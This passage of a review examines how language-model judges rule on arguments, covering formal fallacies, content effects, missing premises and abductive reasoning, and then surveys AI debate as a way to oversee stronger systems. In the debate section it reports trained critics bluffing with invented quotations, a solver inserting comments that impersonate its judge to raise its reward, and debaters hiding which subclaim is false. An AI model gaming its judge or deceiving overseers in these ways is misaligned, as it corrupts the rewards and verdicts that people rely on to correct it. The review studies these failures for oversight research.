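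The verdict under that rule doesn't depend on how common the other cause is, so it is the same in the town where 2% of dry nights leave the ground wet as in the town where 30% do. On the generated examples, the models correctly named AC between 0% of the time (Llama 3.1 405B) and 95% of the time (o3-mini and both versions of Claude 3.7), and DA between 45% and 100% of the time. These figures measure how well the models identify the textbook categories. A model with a high score might still fail to distinguish good inferences of these forms from bad ones.

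None of these studies tested how a model rules on AC or DA when the background rate or the available alternative explanations vary. A direct test would be easy to build by extending the example of the two towns. The table below adds two more towns, and in every town rain leaves the ground wet 90% of the time. The arguers say "it has probably rained" (AC) or "the ground is probably dry" (DA).

| Nights with rain | Dry nights that leave the ground wet | AC, probability of rain: before → after | DA, probability of dry ground: before → after |
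|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.05 → 0.70 | 0.94 → 0.98 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.67 → 0.70 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.39 → 0.40 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

A good judge should accept the AC conclusion in the first and last towns and reject it in the second and third. It should accept the DA conclusion in every town except the third. If the arguer says "must" instead of "probably", it should reject both conclusions in all four towns. A judge that rules on form alone would give the same verdict in every case.

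We should ask the model separately whether the conclusion necessarily follows, whether it is probably true, and whether the premises make it more probable. For AC in the second town, the correct answers are no, no and yes. If we ask only whether the argument is a fallacy, we can't tell which of these questions the model has answered, and the experiments on wording suggest that its answer would depend heavily on the phrasing.

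Half of the items could state the rates, and the other half could describe the place and leave the model to estimate the rates, as a judge usually has to. Some versions should mention sprinklers without changing how common they are, because people accept affirming the consequent less readily when the text names an alternative cause, and a model might do the same. Modus ponens and modus tollens should appear in the same settings, so that a model can't score well just by accepting or rejecting everything.

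Two of the DA arguments in the table can also show whether a judge is rating the argument or just its conclusion. In both the second and fourth towns, dry ground has a probability of 0.70 once we learn that it hasn't rained. But learning this raises the probability by only 0.03 in the second town, compared with 0.30 in the fourth. A judge that rates both arguments as equally strong is responding to how likely the conclusion is rather than how much the premises support it.

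## When AI judges accept bad arguments

A judge that rates an argument by how likely its conclusion is will pass bad arguments for conclusions it already believes. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the argument's subject matter sways a judgment that should depend only on the argument's form. People often accept invalid arguments with true conclusions and reject valid ones with false conclusions. Language models make the same mistakes, though less often when they reason in writing before they answer.

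### Believable conclusions

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters on 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises about categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. One valid example is "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats." One invalid example is "No dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines." The invalid example's conclusion is true, but its premises give no reason to believe it. The models had to judge only validity, so accepting an invalid argument counted as an error whether or not its conclusion was true.

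| Model | Invalid, true conclusion: passed | Invalid, false conclusion: passed | Valid, true conclusion: rejected | Valid, false conclusion: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5% | 2.0% | 0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with written reasoning | 13.4% | 0% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, with written reasoning | 0.9% | 0.1% | 4.7% | 7.5% |

When it didn't write out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B accepted about a third of the invalid arguments that had true conclusions, but only one in fifty of those that had false ones. A developer who tested this judge only on arguments with absurd conclusions, such as "some dogs are cats", would report a miss rate of 2%. The rate in real use would be much higher, because people seldom argue for absurd conclusions.

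The researchers then looked for a cause in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads. They averaged the activations just before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid". The result is a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, by asking the model whether the conclusions were true on their own. In the two models in the table, these directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had almost no similarity to the directions for two other yes-or-no concepts, including whether a request is harmless, so the overlap is not just a general tendency to answer "yes".

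Adding the truth direction while a model was judging validity could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting it could do the reverse. Content effects also tended to be larger in models and prompts where the truth and validity directions were more similar. But written reasoning reduced the content effect without making the directions less similar, so their similarity can't be the whole explanation. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that models learn the association from ordinary text, where valid arguments usually also have true premises.

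As a remedy, they tried pushing the models' activations away from those typical of judging truth and towards those typical of judging validity. Their measure of the content effect is 0 when plausibility makes no difference and 1 when it determines every verdict. In Qwen2.5-32B, the effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on plausibility. The remedy worked better in Qwen3-14B, where the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%.

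This remedy suits a judge that checks proofs, but a judge of everyday arguments has to consider subject matter to estimate the background rate.

### Bare instances of the two forms

A test can keep beliefs out by using statements nobody has an opinion about. In 2024, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang published an early case study of how language models reason with conditionals and with words like "might" and "must". Wang and Shi (2025) followed it with 24,000 questions in 24 logical forms, in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*. In one question, John is reading a book if Jane isn't watching a show, and John is reading a book. The model must say whether we can infer that Jane isn't watching a show. Inferring this would be affirming the consequent (AC), so the right answer is no. Wang and Shi also collected 710 answers from people across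 all the forms.

| | MP accepted | MT accepted | AC rejected | DA rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 62.8% | 22.5% | 41.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.3% | 2.3% | 64.8% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.3% | 51.5% | 66.1% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 91.9% | 99.1% | 63.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | 100% | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are the share of answers that were right, except for Mixtral and Llama, where they are the average probability that the model gave to the right answer.

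People accepted AC more than three-quarters of the time, which is another reason not to train a validity checker on untrained people's labels. Some may have applied a weaker standard, since they were asked what "we can infer" and not what necessarily follows. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, rejected every instance of AC and DA in its sample. It made no mistakes on plain statements and erred only on questions about what is certain, such as "it is certain that John is reading a book". So a reasoning model could already pass the textbook test in 2024, and a judge's success on it today is little evidence of how the judge would handle a real argument.

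The other models' results show that testing only some argument forms can be misleading. Mixtral usually rejected denying the antecedent (DA), but it almost always rejected modus tollens (MT) too, so it wasn't distinguishing the invalid form from the valid one. Gemini 1.5 Pro was nearly perfect on AC but accepted the invalid inference in more than a third of the DA questions.

The "probability" in the paper's title refers to how probable the wording is, not the conclusion. Earlier research had found that models do better on less surprising text, meaning text to which they assign a higher probability. Wang and Shi confirmed this, but the correlation between surprise and performance was only −0.09, and the logical form of the question was also an important predictor. Replacing the activities with nonsense words made the text about three times as surprising on the usual measure, yet the differences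 between the logical forms largely remained.

### Missing premises

A judge can also accept a bad step by silently supplying the missing premise. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from proofs that models wrote for a set of 900 logic problems. One problem included the rule that anything operational and equipped with dispensers is controlled. The model QwQ-32B inferred "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule. The language models serving as judges accepted the step, but Prover9, a program that checks logical proofs, rejected it because the cited premises don't entail the conclusion.

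This single example doesn't show how often judges fill gaps, but Wu and colleagues measured how often different checkers agreed with human experts, who were four of the paper's own authors. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them on 86.1% of steps and 83.9% of whole proofs, even though it could consult a correct proof. Their own system agreed on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of proofs without one. It used a language model only to translate each step into formal logic, and Prover9 then ruled on it. Judges can also err by rejecting sound steps, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did with one that combined several inferences.

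Mittal and Arike (2026) provide broader evidence in *C2-Faith*. They took 450 solutions to mathematics problems, each with every step marked correct by human annotators, and deleted some of the middle steps. Three judges then scored each solution from 0 to 4 for how completely it showed the reasoning.

| Judge | Average score with 70% of middle steps deleted | Solutions scoring 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
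| GPT-4.1 | 2.95 | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.29 | 74.6% |
| o4-mini | 2.91 | 57.1% |

When GPT-4.1 could see the full solution and a list of the deleted steps, it gave an average score of only 2.17. No person checked those reference scores, so we don't know exactly how generous the judges were. But all three gave most of these solutions high marks even with more than half of the middle missing. They seem to have assumed that a coherent solution was complete.

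An AI judge should often fill gaps in everyday arguments, because speakers leave out what their listeners already know. But it must add only true premises, even if a false one would help the argument. For instance, it shouldn't assume that sprinklers are rare in a town full of them.

A proof is valid only if its stated premises are enough to establish the conclusion. A judge that may add any premise has no grounds to reject any argument, because it can always add "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", which turns the argument into modus ponens.

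Mathematicians leave out routine steps only when the reader can derive them from what the proof has already established. By that standard QwQ-32B's omission was minor, because the missing rule was on the problem's list of premises. The step failed because the checker had to test each conclusion against the premises cited for it. A teacher marking an ordinary essay could reasonably overlook the omission.

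### Altered steps

Mittal and Arike also tested whether judges notice a wrong step. A language model rewrote one step in each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed. For instance, it might change "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". In the first test, the judge saw the preceding steps and ruled on the next one. In the second, it read the whole solution and had to find the faulty step. The researchers repeated both tests on the original solutions to measure false alarms.

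| Judge | Altered steps missed | Sound steps flagged | Altered step located exactly | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges were much better at assessing a single step than at finding the fault in a whole solution. They flagged between 40% and 55% of the complete solutions that had no error, so their report of a mistake somewhere in a solution was weak evidence that it had one.

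The best judge depends on which error matters more. Mittal and Arike recommend o4-mini because it has the largest gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. But someone who mainly wants to avoid passing bad steps should compare the judges' likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more often a judge passes a sound step than an altered one. DeepSeek-V3.1 passes 70.4% of sound steps and 5.3% of altered ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that the step is sound by about 13. The factor is about 11 for o4-mini and only 5 for GPT-4.1. Because DeepSeek is stricter, its pass is slightly more informative than o4-mini's, but it also raises many more false alarms.

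Rejecting any step that at least one of the three judges flags would catch over 98% of the altered steps. It would also reject at least 29.6% of the sound ones, since DeepSeek alone flags that many.

The flawed steps that o4-mini missed tended to contain fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught. It detected 93% to 95% of changes to a single number or operator, but only 81% of moderate rewrites, which changed more of the wording and still read naturally. This pattern is worrying for everyday arguments, which contain few symbols, although the experiment covered only mathematics. When o4-mini wrongly accepted a step, its explanation often stated that the step "directly follows", so a confident explanation doesn't show that the judge checked the step.

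The judges may have been right to accept some of the altered steps, because nobody reported checking by hand that every one was wrong. The evidence that they were wrong is indirect. All three judges caught 79.8% of them, so most must have been clear enough errors.

### Explanations

A judge of explanations has to decide whether a hypothesis would account for the observations, not whether it follows from them. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tasks using 216 problems of each kind. In its standard example, taken from Peirce, everything that was in the bag is white and these balls are white, so a reasonable hypothesis is that the balls were in the bag. In each problem, the model chose between a statement, its negation and "neither".

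Without worked examples, GPT-4 got 42% of the abductive problems right and 72% of the deductive ones, where random guessing would get about 33%. It got none of the 108 abductive problems whose right answer was "neither". In one of them, everything waterproof is sold at the shop and these shoes are waterproof. It follows that the shoes are sold at the shop, but that doesn't explain why they are waterproof. All 108 problems include a valid conclusion of this kind among the options, and GPT-4 chose it in 103. It seems to have answered "what follows?" instead of "what would explain this?", rather than accepting any explanation at all. A judge that made the same mistake would accept a true but irrelevant statement as an explanation.

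The 108 deductive problems whose right answer was "neither" are more informative about formal fallacies, because each invites the model to commit AC or DA, with "all" and "no" in place of "if". GPT-4 correctly chose "neither" in 44% of them without examples and in 94% after seeing eight worked examples. But examples don't reliably help, since Llama-3-8B fell from 31% to zero.

These scores are outdated. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers limited each answer to ten tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room for written reasoning. The o1 results are a better guide to how reasoning models handle the bare forms.

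The abductive problems also can't show whether a model accepts weak explanations, because the answer key doesn't account for the background rate. Suppose a room contains 100 balls, and the 20 in a bag are all white. If 4 of the other 80 are white, a white ball picked at random has a probability of 20/24, or 0.83, of coming from the bag. If 60 of the others are white, the probability is 20/80, or 0.25, compared with 0.20 before we knew the colour. "It was in the bag" is correct under the key either way.

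*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, divides abduction into generating possible explanations and selecting the best one. The bag problem offers only one explanation, so the model never has to compare it with a rival, such as the possibility that the balls came from a box of white balls on the shelf. Abe and colleagues leave that comparison, and a probabilistic version of the task, to future work. The comparison is the important part for a judge, since most bad explanations fail because a better one was available.

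### Errors that people make too

If an AI judge makes the same mistakes as people, a human reviewer may not notice them. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used the erotetic theory of reasoning to look for such mistakes in language models. According to this theory, people treat the premises as raising a question with several possible answers. When they get new information, they keep the answer that seems to match it and drop the others, sometimes too early.

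Suppose that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because John could have a queen and another player a jack, while Sally has a king and Mary has no ace.

The mistake resembles AC in treating evidence for a conclusion as proof of it. If the first alternative is true, somebody other than Mary has a king, so finding a king in Sally's hand counts in its favour. Suppose the two alternatives are equally likely at first, and Sally has a king with probability 0.5 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Her king then raises the probability of the first alternative from 0.5 to 0.71. On those figures, a person can reasonably conclude that Mary probably has an ace, but would be wrong to say that the premises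 entail that she has one.

The researchers generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy and gave them to 38 models, the newest from early 2025. They presented the problems as stories, such as an alchemist's notes on strange substances, and asked what, if anything, follows. An answer counted as correct only if the premises entailed it. The models averaged 40.6% correct, ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%.

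Models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were ones that the theory predicts for people. The correlation was moderate, at 0.36, and Richardson and colleagues don't claim to know its cause. The overall rate of these human-like errors did not rise significantly with a model's score.

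Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced these fallacies in 27 of the 38 models, even though the order makes no logical difference. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacious answers became correct, as did about two thirds of GPT-4.5's. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, but a judge whose verdict depends on which premise comes first is responding to something other than the argument's logic.

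These models drew their own conclusions rather than judging someone else's. A model that falls for the card problem would probably also accept an argument that makes the same mistake, but the study did not test this. The researchers built the problems by modifying MP, MT, a version of MP with "all", and a simple case of the error in the card problem. They did not use AC or DA as starting points.

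### Sufficient and necessary conditions

"If p then q" makes p sufficient for q, but affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent both treat p as necessary too. Lawyers can easily make this mistake. An advocate might argue that a search was unlawful because the police had no warrant, even though the owner's consent would also have made it lawful.

Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested whether language models would object to such arguments. They had models play US Supreme Court justices, using transcripts of cases argued in the first half of 2024. In one test, the advocate's latest statement contained one of ten kinds of flaw, such as confusing sufficient and necessary conditions, and they checked whether the simulated justice's next question challenged the flaw.

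The models caught many of the confusions between sufficient and necessary conditions, and the best ones caught over 80% of the flaws in seven of the ten categories. All of them had trouble with misused numbers and unrepresentative samples. This suggests that an AI judge may be better at noticing the logical mistake in denying the antecedent than at estimating how often the consequent occurs without the antecedent, though the test did not ask for such estimates.

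The models probably did well partly because they were playing justices, who are supposed to press the advocate. Detection also improved when the prompt included an instruction to point out even minor logical errors. Every statement in this test contained a flaw, so a model that challenged everything would have done well. The simulated justices were also more combative than the real ones. Yet when advocates switched to arguing for the other side, the models objected less than 10% of the time. An instruction to look for logical errors may therefore help a judge catch those errors but not other flaws. It could also make a judge flag more sound arguments, since wording strongly affected false alarms in the fallacy detectors. This test could not measure that effect.

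## Judging a debate between two AI advocates

The simulated justices had to find the flaw in an advocate's argument by themselves, but in a debate an opposing advocate has a reason to point it out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and that a person or a weaker model decide which is right. They wanted a way to oversee systems that know more than their supervisors. A judge who couldn't answer the question alone may still follow a dispute over one step of the answer, and they hoped lies would be harder to defend than to refute.

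An advocate who argues from evidence to a cause can win by not mentioning other possible causes, because a judge with only general knowledge may not think of them. The opponent has a reason to mention them, but it is easier to reply that the argument affirms the consequent (AC). Every argument of this form does, including the good ones, so a judge who rewards that reply will reject sound arguments too.

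### A rival explanation or the fallacy's name

Suppose two models are debating whether a new software release has a memory leak. The first argues that a server with the leak would always crash overnight, that the server crashed last night, and that the release therefore probably has the leak. One release in five has had such a leak, and servers without one have crashed on 3% of nights. Out of 1,000 releases, 200 would have the leak and crash, and 24 of the other 800 would crash anyway, so the probability of a leak is 200/224, or 0.89.

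If the opponent replies that this is affirming the consequent, the judge learns nothing about the server, because the opponent could have said the same whether or not the release has a leak. The reply would be enough to rebut the first model only if that model had claimed that the crash proves the leak.

A much better reply is that engineers were working on the power supply last night, and that 40% of the servers running the old release, which has no leak, crashed during the work. This raises the background crash rate, which lowers the likelihood ratio from about 33 to 2.5. The first model may have known about the power work and left it out. It can still answer that the server's memory filled up just before the crash. In the last row of the table, this happens in 90% of crashes with a leak and 10% of other crashes.

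| What the judge has accepted | Crash rate without a leak | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about last night | 3% | 0.20 |
| The server crashed | 3% | 0.89 |
| The argument is a case of AC | 3% | 0.89 |
| The power work crashed 40% of servers without a leak | 40% | 0.38 |
| The memory filled up before the crash | 40% | 0.85 |

If an opponent says only that something else could have crashed the server, the judge should ask how often that happens, especially since people tend to accept affirming the consequent less readily as soon as the text names another cause.

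An opponent trained to win will give whatever replies the judge rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Google model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic, with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In early trials without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length.

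With limits of up to 150 words, the critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to nitpick the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were meant to be real or complex. It did this even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The nitpicking rarely won a majority of votes. But when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its verdict to under fifty words, the critic mostly bluffed, often with invented quotations, and easily swayed the judge. Naming a fallacy would be a similar move, since it is short and requires no knowledge of the case, though the paper doesn't report any critic doing it.

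Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge but not the standard one. In the server debate, the judge hears about the memory only if the first model can reply.

Even with these faults, debate was better than training the solver against the judge with no critic. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. The solver's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the correct answers. With debate, accuracy also stayed close to its peak as training continued, which matters more when nobody has an answer key for deciding when to stop.

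### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Many arguments are too long for a judge to check in full. In a recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to attack, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. A dishonest debater can defeat this method by splitting the claim so that the opponent can't tell which subclaim is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits this into claims that the number has no factor in one range, none in the next, and so on. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor, so the opponent doesn't know which range to attack.

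In their prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, the opponent can express doubt without locating the error. It works as follows.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward, which is larger on average if the estimator thinks the prover's answer is likely.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
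3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A fixed rule determines what these imply for the original claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with larger payoffs each round.
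6. In the last round, a human judge rules on the remaining claim, and the payoff depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that ruling.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.3, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply 0.8, the prover gains 0.5 times the weight for that round. An estimator that wrongly doubts a good argument is therefore penalized, either when its probabilities are inconsistent or when the human judge rules.

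In the prime number example, suppose the prover splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges. Exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. The estimator can say so and give each a 10% chance of being the false one, which implies that the number isn't prime. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's 90% estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little.

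An honest prover is sure to come out ahead only if the argument is stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, so a lower ρ is better. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

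An argument that needs all twenty of its premises has a ρ of 20, so 1% uncertainty in each premise can produce as much as 20% uncertainty in the conclusion, the worst case under Adams's rule. Long chains of deduction are therefore among the least stable arguments, while conclusions that rest on many separate observations can be very stable.

If the argument isn't stable, an honest estimator can still prevent a dishonest prover from winning on average, using a comparable amount of computation as long as each claim has only a few subclaims. But the protocol may then reject correct arguments too, in order to avoid accepting wrong ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could leave mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability.

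In October 2026, a group that included some of the same researchers published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues). The first debater states which subclaims are true. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in a few of them. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random for the next round, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters.

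Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so a paper picked at random from the 66 will be one of them at least a quarter of the time. If the first debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The opponent can win by pointing out that the argument is this fragile.

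With three rounds and a ρ of 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and 200 debates have about a 96% chance. Checking everything would require examining 99³ final claims, or nearly a million. The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does.

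### Inductive steps under these protocols

Both protocols test the subclaims but not the rule for inferring the claim from them. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on this rule beforehand, and that it gives the right answer whenever the answers to the subclaims are right. AC doesn't satisfy the second assumption. For example, the debaters might adopt a rule that infers a leak from two subclaims, that a leak always crashes the server and that the server crashed. Both subclaims could then survive every challenge even though the release has no leak.

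The debaters can avoid this by debating a claim about probability, such as that the crash makes a leak at least 80% likely. The subclaims could be that at least one release in five has such a leak, that the leak always causes a crash, that a server without it had at most a 3% chance of crashing last night, and that the server did crash. The conclusion now follows from the subclaims by Bayes' theorem, and the opponent can attack the third by citing the power work. The argument needs all four subclaims, so its ρ is 4, as in the drug example.

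This settles only whether the crash supports the conclusion as strongly as the first debater says. Another observation, such as the state of the memory, could still change the answer to whether the release has a leak. The protocols' guarantee also assumes that the human judge's final ruling is correct, so it doesn't help if the last claim is the crash rate on a night with power work and the judge has no good way of estimating it.

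### What judges gain from debate

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong. They measure whether the judge reaches the right answer. None of the three experiments below separated the debaters' sound arguments from their fallacious ones, so they are evidence about debate in general and only indirect evidence about fallacies.

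Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted either as two debaters or as one consultant. GPT-4o could cite sources, and the participants could ask questions. The paper reports 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

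In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. In the basic debate condition, each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

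| Human judges | Debate: right before → after | Consultancy: right before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but consultancy did not help overall. The gain in the second study is statistically significant. However, the percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 judges, and with so few, a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Independent votes helped more than discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time.

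In the COVID-19 study, when a consultant argued for the wrong answer and nobody argued the other side, only 49.3% of judges who had started with the right answer still had it at the end.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Carro and colleagues found that, for models with no induced beliefs, debate significantly raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and significantly lowered the small open model Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The larger models' training data probably included many of the answers, and their final accuracy was well above that of the human judges. So the paper's title is right about who improved, but it doesn't mean that people were the better judges. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges did about as well as people (69.8% against 70.1%), and better (78.5%) when the researchers gave them human-like personas.

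*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, a proposer solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic from the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model labelled it correct or incorrect. The score in the table is macro-F1, which counts correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the solution itself.

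| Debater and judge | Change in score from consultancy to debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

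Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped mainly by getting judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

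This suggests that an objection is most useful when it gives the judge something to check. A critic of a program can name an input that produces the wrong output, and the judge can work through the program on that input. The claim that a power failure crashed 40% of the servers is just as specific, but the judge needs the server records to check it. A charge of affirming the consequent gives the judge only the argument's form to check, and neither side in the server debate disputed the form.

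### Models facing fallacious arguments

A smaller group of experiments tests fallacies directly, by having one model try to change another's mind. An early example is LOGICOM, from *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 argued for 200 claims on controversial topics, such as whether declawing a cat should be illegal, and in some debates a helper model rewrote its arguments to include fallacies. With the fallacies, GPT-3.5 convinced another copy of itself of 37% of the claims, up from 29% without them, and convinced GPT-4 of 67%, up from 37%. The abstract gives the relative increases as 41% and 69%, but these averages give about 28% and 81%.

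These topics have no agreed answers, so a model that changed its position was not necessarily wrong. The helper's list of fallacies also included "false information", which is not a reasoning error.

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, LoFa, which uses 1,952 questions with checkable answers. The model must first answer a question correctly, then keep its answer when given a false claim without any supporting argument, such as that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust (it is oxygen). The model is then given up to three arguments for that claim, all using the same one of ten fallacies, and answers the question again after each. A hasty generalisation might be that sand is mostly silicon dioxide, so silicon must be the most common element.

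The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model had not switched to a wrong answer after three arguments. The figures are simple averages over the four question sets, and a few differ from the averages printed in the paper.

| Model | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority | Slippery slope | Circular reasoning | All ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 44 | 59 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
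| Llama-3.1-70B | 20 | 45 | 72 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29 | 57 | 80 | 88 | 93 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56 | 59 | 40 | 73 | 70 | 66 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 78 | 67 | 91 | 89 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87 | 85 | 80 | 88 | 93 | 89 |

The Llama models were especially vulnerable to equivocation, which uses a word in two senses, and the largest did little better than the smallest. The two GPT models were most often swayed by appeals to authority. On one set of questions, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it 7 to 13 percentage points more resistant to most of the fallacies but slightly less resistant to appeals to authority. All six models are several generations old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

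It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to the fallacies. DeepSeek-R1 first invented plausible "facts" to support each false claim, and the model that wrote the arguments could use these along with true facts from Wikipedia. The earlier test with the bare claim doesn't rule out the influence of the invented facts, because it included no evidence. If an argument cites an invented survey of the Earth's crust, a model that changes its answer may have reasoned correctly from a false report it trusted. This could matter most for appeals to authority, whose strength depends on whether the source is real. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same invented facts without the fallacy, and the same fallacy without the invented facts.

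The test also includes no good arguments for changing an answer, so a model that never changed its mind would score 100%. None of the ten fallacies is affirming the consequent or denying the antecedent, so LoFa doesn't measure whether an advocate can persuade a model by hiding the other causes of a wet lawn or a crashed server.

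## How to rule on an argument, and how to test the judge

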